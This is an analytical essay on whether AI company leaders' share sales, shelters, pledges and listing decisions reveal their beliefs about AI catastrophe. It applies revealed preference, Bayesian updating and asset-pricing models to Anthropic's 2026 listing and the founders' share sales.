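# What AI leaders' money and life choices reveal about their beliefs on catastrophe

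## Why compare what AI leaders say with how they live?

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say publicly that the technology could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, yet they continue to build it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (the developer of Claude), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it.

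Since September 2026, the leaders have called for slower AI development. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the big laboratories of "gambling with our lives" (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*). Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI,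 called for a slower pace the same day (Business Standard, 2026, *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety*). Hassabis agreed, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, about ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

People who hear AI leaders warn of catastrophe and then read the financial news have reason to wonder what those leaders really think. Asking them again doesn't help much, because giving a warning takes little effort and nobody can check a probability of extinction against the outcome. So observers look at choices that have personal consequences for the leaders: the shares they hold, sell or refuse, the wealth they promise to give away, the shelters they reportedly own, and the plans they make for decades ahead.

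### Talk, choices and what they cost

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. Suppose a man says the day will stay dry, then puts an umbrella in his bag. A neighbour who sees him do it can infer that he thinks there is some chance of rain, but not that he expects it. A light umbrella is worth carrying against even a small risk, and he may keep it in that bag all year.

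Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A used-car owner who praises the engine to a buyer is engaging in cheap talk, even if the engine is excellent. The buyer can't tell from the praise whether the engine is good, because an owner with a bad engine would say the same thing.

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a belief because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold that belief. Suppose a man selling a car praises it, then offers to pay for every repair over the next two years. The offer will lose him money if he knows the gearbox is failing, but he expects to pay almost nothing if he trusts the car. The buyer therefore learns something from the offer that she couldn't learn from his praise.

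AI leaders give up little by warning the public about AI, though probably not nothing. A chief executive who talks about extinction may attract regulators and frighten customers, but he may also attract investors, who like to hear that a product is powerful. It is hard to tell from outside which effect is larger. Warnings in formal documents don't settle what leaders believe either. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing warned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’* notes that a risk's presence in a filing doesn't indicate how likely it is. A company that leaves a danger out of such a document may later face shareholder lawsuits, and it loses very little by adding another paragraph of warnings.

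Altman's decision to keep OpenAI off the stock market in 2026 looks more like a costly signal, since a listing might have valued the company at a trillion dollars. He told *Fortune* that, with everything happening in safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. But as Ma (2026) notes in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, the *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. A top consideration was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. Markets were also volatile. A company unworried about extinction might also have waited for a calmer year, so the delay is weaker evidence of fear than Altman's explanation alone suggests.

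### What the leaders say about the odds

The comparison starts with what AI leaders say about p(doom), the field's shorthand for a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) shows how widely these estimates vary. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, said 10–20% in August 2026, and told the same interviewer that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

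Altman's beliefs about the risk are harder to determine than the other leaders'. On 30 July 2026 a reporter asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Six weeks later he told *Fortune* that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade is unacceptable. This was a judgement about acceptable risk, not an estimate of the odds. Altman said he did not know how anyone could arrive at such a figure, and that the duty to avoid the risk was the same at ten, eight or six per cent (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had not taken a risk of that size and would not (Shontell, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, 2026).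 On 18 November, at a conference in New York, he asked for "more caution, not less" and again gave no figure (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

"Stated risk" means the probability of AI catastrophe that a person gives in public. Sutskever and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, come up mainly in connection with shelters. Their words in the table below are from the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, and neither man gives a stated risk in that article.

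| Person | Stated risk | Recent or best-known public words |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 10–25%, as Shontell and Scribner reported in September 2026 | Late November 2026: "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors (The Straits Times) |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No figure given; "very low" in July 2026 (TMZ) | 18 November 2026: the industry needs more caution (TheWrap) |
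| Elon Musk (xAI, SpaceX) | 10–20% (Shontell) or around 20% (Scribner), both September 2026 | 12 September 2026: AI development needs to slow down (Business Standard) |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No figure given | September 2026: agrees with Amodei's call to slow down (Exame) |
| Ilya Sutskever (formerly OpenAI) | No figure given | 2023: a reported remark about building a bunker (BBC) |
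| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No figure given | 2024: denies that he is building a doomsday bunker (BBC) |

Only two of the six have a reported estimate, and those estimates are less reliable than they look. Both reporters give them second-hand and without dates, so either man may have changed his mind since. It is also unclear which outcomes the estimates cover. Scribner applies Amodei's range to "a catastrophic outcome" and notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

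The estimates also cover different periods. In a post quoted by Business Standard, a current Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% "within the next decade". The figure Altman called unacceptable covered only the rest of this decade, roughly four years. Someone could accept the employee's estimate and still think most of the danger lies after 2030.

Taken at face value, even the top of Amodei's range leaves a 75% chance that no catastrophe happens. His longer writing fits that estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them, but he also rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. We should expect someone who holds both views to prepare for a long future and worry about losing it, so his conduct is harder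 to interpret than that of someone who is sure either way.

### Two opposite suspicions

Some observers, citing bunkers, suspect that the leaders fear more than they admit. The BBC article discusses the reported shelters of technology billionaires, then suggests that many people building AI also seem deeply afraid of it. Amodei has given this suspicion some support. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If he is right, public reassurance from AI companies has been a poor guide to what insiders thought.

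Other observers suspect that the leaders fear less than they claim. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, argues that AI executives have a lot to gain from frightening investors, because a technology powerful enough to devastate humanity must be worth owning. He points out that Amodei's January essay appeared while Anthropic was seeking billions of dollars at a valuation of $350 billion. Vince Lynch, who runs the AI company IV.AI, told the BBC that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that humans do, is "great marketing". Lynch was speaking about claims of AI's power, not its danger, but both work as marketing in much the same way. Skeptics cite the shares that leaders keep, Anthropic's listing, and the fact that some leaders are raising children for a future they call uncertain.

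A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a statement, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false. Amodei would have had the same motive to publish the essay if he believed every line of it. The fact that the leaders keep building AI doesn't prove much either. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis discussed slowing down and named "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not, according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. That argument may be self-serving, but a person who expects a less careful rival to build the technology anyway can fear it and still build it. Private choices are therefore more interesting than corporate ones, because no rival forces a chief executive to buy a shelter or keep a pension.

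Both suspicions also depend on a statement that the conduct contradicts, and the table has few of these. Zuckerberg has given no estimate, so nobody can say that a shelter shows he is more afraid than he claims. Sutskever signed the extinction statement in the same year as the reported bunker remark, so he was hardly hiding any fear he had.

### Three kinds of bad outcome

The word "catastrophe" covers events that call for different preparations. An unsurvivable catastrophe kills everyone or leaves no future in which private wealth or shelter helps. Hubinger has warned of this kind, saying that AI could kill all humans. A survivable disaster is a severe event, such as a pandemic, war or collapse of order, in which preparation improves a person's chances. In a passage of his January essay that Tangermann quotes, Amodei describes one in which terrorists with AI tools kill millions by misusing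 biology. Billions of people would survive such an attack, and a stocked house far from a city might improve a person's odds of being among them.

Social upheaval is a third kind of catastrophe, and it could happen without the technology itself killing anyone. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and he has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Altman told TMZ that the odds of extinction are very low, but that the concentration of wealth and power is among his greatest concerns. The personal danger for a billionaire is that the public will turn against the rich.

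Different choices are evidence of beliefs about different outcomes. A bunker is a hedge, a purchase that is useful if a feared outcome happens. It would help its owner in a survivable disaster or perhaps a revolt, but not if everyone dies. Retirement savings and plans for a very long life only make sense if there is a future to enjoy them in, so they are mostly evidence of what a person believes about unsurvivable catastrophe and of their timeline, their estimate of how soon AI will match or exceed humans. Bodyguards, a second citizenship and large gifts to the public make the most sense for someone who worries about upheaval. The same choice can also have several motives. Exame lists AI among the reasons billionaires buy refuges, along with war, climate disasters, social instability and a popular backlash against concentrated wealth.

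Suppose two executives both publicly put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%. Anna means an 18% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of a severe pandemic. Ben means a 1% chance of extinction, a 9% chance of a pandemic or war, and a 10% chance of mass unemployment and revolt. A shelter would help with only a tenth of the risk Anna sees, but with nearly half of the risk Ben sees, and more if it also kept out a mob. If Ben builds a bunker and Anna doesn't, an outsider who knows only their public figures may conclude that Ben is secretly more afraid of extinction, when he thinks it is far less likely than she does.

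## When does a private choice reveal a belief about catastrophe?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a private choice, such as building a bunker, should change an observer's view of what someone believes. The observer starts with the odds that the person holds a belief, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the choice is if the person holds the belief than if they don't.

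### How far one choice should move an observer

The figures in this example are invented. An executive is "worried" if he thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% or more, and "unworried" if he thinks it is 1% or less. The example leaves out everyone in between. The observer has no idea which kind of executive he is, so she starts by assuming a 50% chance that he is worried.

Suppose the executive buys a country retreat. Rich people like the countryside whether or not they are worried about catastrophe, so suppose 55% of worried executives and 50% of unworried ones own a retreat. The likelihood ratio is then 55 divided by 50, or 1.1. If the odds that he is worried were even before the purchase, they become 1.1 to 1, and the probability rises only from 50% to about 52%.

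Suppose an AI executive refuses a fortune. If 5% of executives who are worried about catastrophe would refuse it, and only 0.5% of unworried ones would, then a worried executive is ten times as likely to refuse. The refusal raises the probability that he is worried from 50% to about 91%. This is strong evidence even though 95% of worried executives would have taken the money.

| Invented choice | Worried who do it | Unworried who do it | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
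|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a retreat | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Buys no retreat | 45% | 50% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Refuses a fortune | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 91% |
| Accepts a fortune | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 49% |

The last row weakens the argument that nobody who feared AI would take money from it. Nearly everyone accepts the fortune, so accepting it is hardly any evidence that a person is calm about AI, though refusing it is strong evidence of worry.

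Two people can also see the same refusal and reasonably disagree about what the executive believes, if they started with different estimates. An observer who first saw only a 10% chance that he was worried would raise it to about 53% after the refusal, not 91%.

Weak evidence can add up, but slowly. About 24 choices as uninformative as the retreat would provide as much evidence as one refusal, but only if they were independent, and such choices usually aren't. A man who values his privacy may buy a retreat, hire guards and get a second passport for the same reason, so an observer who multiplies the three likelihood ratios counts that preference three times.

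Nobody knows the percentages for real executives. The observer has to estimate them by considering why a worried or an unworried person would make the choice, and those reasons depend on what people want as well as what they believe.

### The same choice fits many beliefs

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out the classic method for inferring beliefs from choices. In his framework, each act open to a person has a consequence in each possible state of the world. If the person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, an observer can work out a probability for every state and a utility (a number for how good a consequence is) such that the person always picks the act with the highest expected utility. In practice, the method relies on bets. A woman who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

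That inference holds only if $100 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Economists call this state-independent utility. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that Savage's axioms don't imply it. Economists assume it by tacit convention, so the probabilities they calculate may not be what the person believes. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) quotes Savage's reply to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which he called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it" until something better came along.

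*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works through a case that Aumann sketched. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the chances are even. A decision theorist tries to discover this belief by letting him bet money on the outcome. If her death would devastate him so much that money no longer mattered to him, he bets everything on her survival, and the theorist concludes that he thinks her death is impossible. If her death would only halve his enjoyment of each dollar, he bets as though survival were twice as likely as death.

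A person who fears extinction is in much the same position as the devastated husband. Money is worthless to him if everyone is dead, so he bets only on people surviving. His bets look just like those of someone who thinks extinction can't happen.

The difficulty goes beyond such extreme cases, because a choice depends on probability multiplied by value, and an observer sees only the result of the multiplication. Suppose an executive is just willing to give up $1 if there is no disaster in order to have $9 if there is one. Here are three explanations that fit equally well:

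- He thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, and a dollar is worth the same to him either way.
- He thinks it is 1%, and a dollar is worth eleven times as much in a disaster, perhaps because it could buy a seat on the last plane out.
- He thinks it is 50%, and a dollar is worth only a ninth as much in a disaster, perhaps because most of the shops have closed.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows more generally that, with two possible states, any probability strictly between zero and one fits a person's choices if the utilities are rescaled to match. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *State-dependent utilities* that the "unique" probability also depends on which outcomes the observer treats as constant in value. In a collapse of order, for example, cash may lose its value while tinned food gains it. The same person would then appear to think collapse is unlikely when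 betting in cash, but likely when betting in tins.

According to Baccelli, if people care what they would receive in some event, an observer can safely conclude only that they give that event a probability above zero. As with the umbrella, a bunker built for safety shows that its owner thinks a disaster in which it would help is possible, but not that he thinks it more likely than his neighbour does. Baccelli also argues that any complete solution has to use information beyond choices, such as what people say they would prefer in hypothetical situations. With AI leaders, that would mean asking them, which brings back the problem of cheap talk. An observer can still make a sensible guess about what a person values, but any conclusion about the person's beliefs then depends on how accurate that guess is.

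The decision to keep building AI is just as hard to interpret, because people who agree about the danger can still choose differently. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. For illustration, he assumes running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If people's enjoyment of extra wealth fades slowly (logarithmic utility), it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If it fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

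Someone could believe the risk is even higher and still choose to build AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching it then raises their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. The calculation leaves out future generations, and the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent". But a self-interested executive could still reason this way, and keep building AI while thinking doom more likely than not.

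### Why extinction risk drops out of a choice between investments

For money in particular, the problem has a precise form. Let *p* be the probability of an unsurvivable catastrophe, and suppose an investor is choosing between portfolios. If the catastrophe happens, wealth is worthless, so he ends up equally badly off whatever he bought. Call the utility of that outcome zero. The value of a portfolio to him is then:

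(1 − *p*) × E[*u*(wealth) | survival] + *p* × 0

The term E[*u*(wealth) | survival] is the utility he can expect from a portfolio if he lives to spend the money. The same factor (1 − *p*) multiplies this term for every portfolio, so as long as survival is possible, *p* doesn't affect which one he prefers.

Suppose AI shares give an investor an expected utility of 8 if he survives, government bonds give him 6, and extinction gives him 0 whichever he holds. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the shares have an expected utility of 7.92 and the bonds 5.94. If the risk is 50%, the figures are 4 and 3. He should buy the shares in both cases, even though he is much worse off in the second.

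Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, get the same result for market prices. They use the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put today on a dollar in each possible future. The weight is zero after extinction because nobody is there to spend the dollar. It could also be zero in a world so rich that everyone can have whatever they want. The relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date therefore depends only on the futures in which money still matters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) likewise write in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that an existential catastrophe would set the return on both stocks and bonds to −100%.

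No asset is a hedge against extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. An executive who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone may have the same reasons to own AI shares, bonds or gold as one who puts the chance at 0.1%. Observers who treat a leader's decision to keep his shares as proof that he doesn't fear extinction are mistaken.

Chow and colleagues contrast extinction with the survivable "rare disasters" that economists use to explain why shares earn more than bonds. These disasters hurt shares and safe bonds by different amounts, so an investor who fears them has a reason to move money from one to the other. A portfolio can therefore give some evidence that its owner fears a war or a pandemic, but none about whether they fear extinction.

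### Spending now or saving for later

The risk of extinction matters when a person chooses between spending money now and saving it. A holiday this year is nearly certain to happen, but one in 2040 depends on humanity surviving until then. The higher the risk, the less a saved dollar is worth compared with one spent today. An executive who sells shares to spend the money therefore reveals something about how likely they think extinction is, but one who sells shares to buy bonds does not.

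There is evidence that people respond this way to risks to their own lives. Chow and colleagues review studies from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. They also cite a study in which people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings may not apply to extinction, because a parent who expects to die young may still save for children who will outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk always makes people more impatient, whereas having descendants can partly offset the effect of individual mortality.

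Great optimism about AI can also make people save less, so low saving alone doesn't show that someone expects catastrophe. If AI is about to make everyone rich, an extra dollar will be worth little to them later, so they have less reason to save it now. In the simplest model that Chow and colleagues use, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*. Here *ρ* is impatience, which includes the risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is people's willingness to shift spending between dates. A higher expected risk of extinction raises *ρ*, faster expected growth raises *g*, and either one pushes up the interest rate because people want to save less.

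Even this prediction about hope has exceptions. Chow and colleagues point out that growth wouldn't discourage saving if people cared only about being richer than others, or if new products kept extra money valuable. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a world where a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, which gives people who expect this a reason to build up wealth beforehand. In Maresca's later work, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), annual growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero.

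These beliefs are hard to separate even in bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which the leading laboratories released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. In their simplest model, this could mean that investors expected consumption to grow more slowly. It could also mean that investors thought an extreme outcome, which could be either extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Other models can explain the same fall in yields with faster growth. Since prices in one of the world's most liquid markets fit all these explanations, a single executive's savings are unlikely to show which belief the executive holds.

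### When the assumptions fail

The portfolio result assumes that extinction risk is unrelated to how well each investment does. This assumption is doubtful for AI shares. Jones argues that AI seems most likely to kill people in the same scenarios where it makes them enormously richer.

Suppose AI is equally likely to become very powerful or to fizzle out. A dollar of AI shares grows to $3 if AI is powerful and shrinks to 50 cents if it fizzles, so the average payoff is $1.75. Now suppose that powerful AI kills everyone half the time, which makes the total risk of extinction 25%. AI is then powerful in only a third of the worlds where people survive, and the average payoff to survivors falls to $1.33. If powerful AI kills everyone 80% of the time, the total risk is 40%, the average payoff to survivors is about 92 cents, and the investor would do better with cash. In this case the choice does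 depend on *p*, and avoiding AI shares is some evidence of fear, although a person who expects AI to disappoint would avoid them too.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where people buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI taking their income. The shares pay off when the owner's wages collapse, so a person may hold them out of fear rather than confidence. A higher chance of extinction weakens this motive, because the shares only protect people who are still alive. The paper deserves some caution because AI agents wrote everything after the preface, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its other propositions is wrong as stated.

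Another assumption is that the investor's own holdings don't change the risk. This is surely true of someone with a few AI shares in a pension, but a founder whose shares carry votes, or whose money pays for the next model, might affect *p*. In the earlier example, the shares are worth 8 and the bonds 6. Even on the extreme assumption that the founder creates the whole risk by keeping the shares and could remove all of it by selling, he would keep them at a 20% risk, because 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 is more than the 6 he would get from bonds. He would sell only if the risk were above 25%. If selling reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, he would keep the shares at almost any level of risk. A founder who thinks his control makes the technology safer has a reason to keep them however frightened he is.

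That founder cares only about himself. Someone who also cares about billions of strangers may think a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a fortune. Such concern for others could be why refusing money is so informative. Among purely selfish executives, the worried would refuse hardly more often than the unworried, and the ratio of ten in the invented example would fall towards one. But a refusal then reflects values as well as beliefs. A very altruistic person who puts the risk at 1% may turn down money that a selfish person who puts it at 20% would accept.

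Wealth might still have value after a catastrophe. If the disaster is survivable, whether a shelter or gold is worth buying depends partly on how likely the disaster is and on the owner's chance of reaching safety.

### What each belief predicts

In the table, "high risk" means a high probability of unsurvivable catastrophe unless the entry says otherwise. "Expected abundance" means a belief that AI will soon make people far richer.

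| Choice | High risk predicts | Low risk predicts | Expected abundance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding AI shares instead of other assets | No change, or fewer AI shares if AI is deadliest when it is most profitable | Ordinary investment motives | More AI shares, for profit or as protection against lost income |
| Saving for later | Less saving | Ordinary saving | Less saving, or more if early wealth buys lasting power |
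| Refusing money from AI | More refusals, mainly among people who care about others or think refusing reduces the risk | Few refusals, for other reasons | Slightly more refusals, if money will soon matter less |
| Giving wealth away | Gifts made soon, especially to reduce the risk; a distant promise costs little | Ordinary giving, often spread over a lifetime | More giving, if money will soon matter less |
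| Buying a shelter | No change for unsurvivable catastrophe; more shelters for survivable disaster | Holiday homes and general caution | No extra shelters, unless the person fears unrest along the way |
| Having children or planning for a very long life | Less of both if the person expects the catastrophe soon, though hope of survival may be enough | Ordinary family and health plans | More interest in long life, if AI is expected to cure ageing |
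| Continuing to build AI | Stopping, unless the expected gains are huge or a rival would build it anyway | Continuing | Continuing, and faster |

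## What do the founders' shares and share sales show?

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about $20 billion of the company's shares. Outsiders know this because a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose what its leaders own. Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, and amended versions followed.

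The holdings in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which took them from the prospectus. The last column shows the value of the shares each founder kept at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in the listing.

| Co-founder | Shares before (millions) | Sold (millions) | Kept (millions) | Value kept, at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | 3.4 | 237.3 | $19.7 billion |
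| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | 3.4 | 238.0 | $19.8 billion |
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | 3.4 | 240.8 | $20.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | 3.4 | 238.9 | $19.8 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | 3.4 | 239.0 | $19.8 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 243.4 | 3.4 | 240.0 | $19.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | 242.9 | 3.4 | 239.5 | $19.9 billion |

The holdings are nearly equal because the founders split the company fairly evenly, as Dario Amodei said on a podcast cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He has the smallest stake of the seven, although some published tables put him first with 245.3 million shares because they include 4.6 million that he can vote but doesn't own. Those shares belong to donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts that hold irrevocable gifts until the donor recommends where the money should go.

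Before the sale, the seven founders together held 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the listing price. Reuters valued them at nearly $150 billion and put the combined stake at about 10% of the company (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)). Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that 846.8 million shares were 5% of Anthropic's "fully diluted" stock, which counts the shares that would exist if everyone with a right to new shares used it. The full count was therefore about 16.9 billion, and the founders held about a tenth of it, which matches Reuters' figure.

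### A sale of 1.4%

Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3,378,378 shares on 20 November at $83, according to the SEC filings that ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* describes. For Dario Amodei the arithmetic is:

- 3,378,378 × $83 = $280.4 million received, before fees and taxes
- 3,378,378 ÷ 240,637,980 = 1.4% of his stake sold
- 237,259,602 × $83 = $19.7 billion kept

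The other five founders sold the same number of shares. Bourgi, in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*, puts the total for all seven at $1.96 billion.

The founders seem to have agreed on a round sum for each of them, which would explain the unusual number of shares and mean that the 1.4% followed from the share price. Anthropic first planned to sell its stock for $70 to $78 a share. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* relays TechCrunch's calculation that 3,378,378 shares at the $74 midpoint come to $250 million. If the company had been worth half as much, the founders would have needed to sell 2.8% to raise the same money, even with the same beliefs about AI.

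The founders' seven sales should also count as one choice. Because the sales were identical, they can't show any disagreement among the founders about how dangerous AI is, and they don't provide seven times as much evidence as one sale.

The founders lost far more from the fall in the share price than they made from their sale, which some press coverage presented as a cash-out just before the fall. On 20 November, the day the Amodeis sold, the price dropped from $97.17 to $88.91. Dario Amodei's remaining shares lost about $2 billion in value that day, seven times what he received for the shares he sold. The shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November, just below the listing price (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*).

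### Why the founders kept the rest

The founders kept 98.6% of their shares, but this is weaker evidence of what they expect from Anthropic because they weren't entirely free to sell. Like most insiders in a listing, they agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the terms. The founders' lock-up lasts until 365 days after the prospectus, which Canelakes dates to 18 November, or until just after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, if that comes first. They may sell up to 29% of the shares it covers from about the 180th day, in mid-May 2027, or slightly earlier if first-quarter results are out. Other directors, officers and staff could sell some shares on the first trading day.

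The lock-up only restricts sales after the listing, so it doesn't explain why the founders sold so little in the listing itself. They and the company could have agreed on a bigger sale.

Vesting explains even less. It is the schedule on which granted shares become the holder's own, usually as a reward for staying. Each founder's total includes 639,500 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to be delivered once conditions are met, and 2,185,400 options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Together these make up only 1.2% of a typical founder's stake.

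#### Taxes and the price of selling

Taxes are a better reason to hold shares. The founders probably paid very little for their original shares, so almost all the proceeds of a sale would be taxable gain. A founder in California could owe more than a third of that gain in federal and state tax. Founders don't owe this tax on shares they keep, and American donors generally don't owe it on the gain in shares they give to charity.

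The founders have said they will give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Someone who plans to give shares away has no reason to sell them first, so the sale is better compared with the 20% that each founder plans to keep. Each sold about 7% of that portion, which is still a small part but looks less like a refusal to sell.

A large sale would also have frightened buyers. If the seven had offered half their shares, they would have added almost 850 million to an offering of 980 million, and investors would have asked what the founders knew. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its share price could fall if people merely expected insiders to sell. So a founder who thought the shares were overpriced might have sold as little as one who thought they were underpriced.

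Insiders sometimes sell shares when a company goes public, so the sale isn't unusual in itself. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) notes that existing holders sold shares in the CoreWeave and Figma listings, but not in those of SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras.

#### Control of the company

Founders often keep their shares to keep their votes. This explanation is weaker at Anthropic, where the founders' power comes mainly from one special share. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The share carries no right to profits, and each founder has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express). According to the prospectus, this voting power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1%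 of voting rights*).

The founders' ordinary shares add little to this. Each founder's personal stake carries about 1.6% of the total vote, so a founder who sells 1.4% of that stake gives up about 0.02 percentage points of the vote. Holding more ordinary shares would not give the founders control of the board either, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

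But the founders can't sell everything and keep their power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC for quitting, for misconduct or other "cause", or for selling too many shares. Founders who believe their votes make AI safer therefore still have a reason to hold a substantial stake, but only enough to stay above some minimum. They presumably didn't think that selling $280 million each would bring them near that minimum.

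#### Optimism, and having enough already

The simplest explanation is that the founders expect the shares to rise. People at Anthropic had good reason to expect this after April 2026, when the company arranged for staff to sell shares to investors at $25.90 each (Financial Express). Investors had set aside up to $6 billion but couldn't buy as much as they wanted because employees wouldn't sell enough, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Exame's *Novos milionários* (2026). By November, the share price had more than tripled.

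Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold shares in April but none in the November listing. He might seem to have more faith in the company than the founders if one looked only at November, and less if one looked only at April. He may just have sold in April because he wanted cash.

Two directors considered buying shares. A donor-advised fund of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, expressed interest in up to $300 million of shares, more than any founder sold. Christopher Liddell and his wife were interested in up to $3 million. These plans weren't binding, but they suggest that some people who knew Anthropic well thought the shares were worth buying at the listing price.

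A founder might also keep his shares without being optimistic. Fear of extinction should make people spend sooner, but there is a limit to how much a person can spend. A founder who paid 37% of his $280 million in tax and expected the world to end in four years could still spend about $44 million a year until then. He would have little personal use for the other $20 billion, so he might leave it in Anthropic because he had no reason to move it, as might a founder who expected to live to 100.

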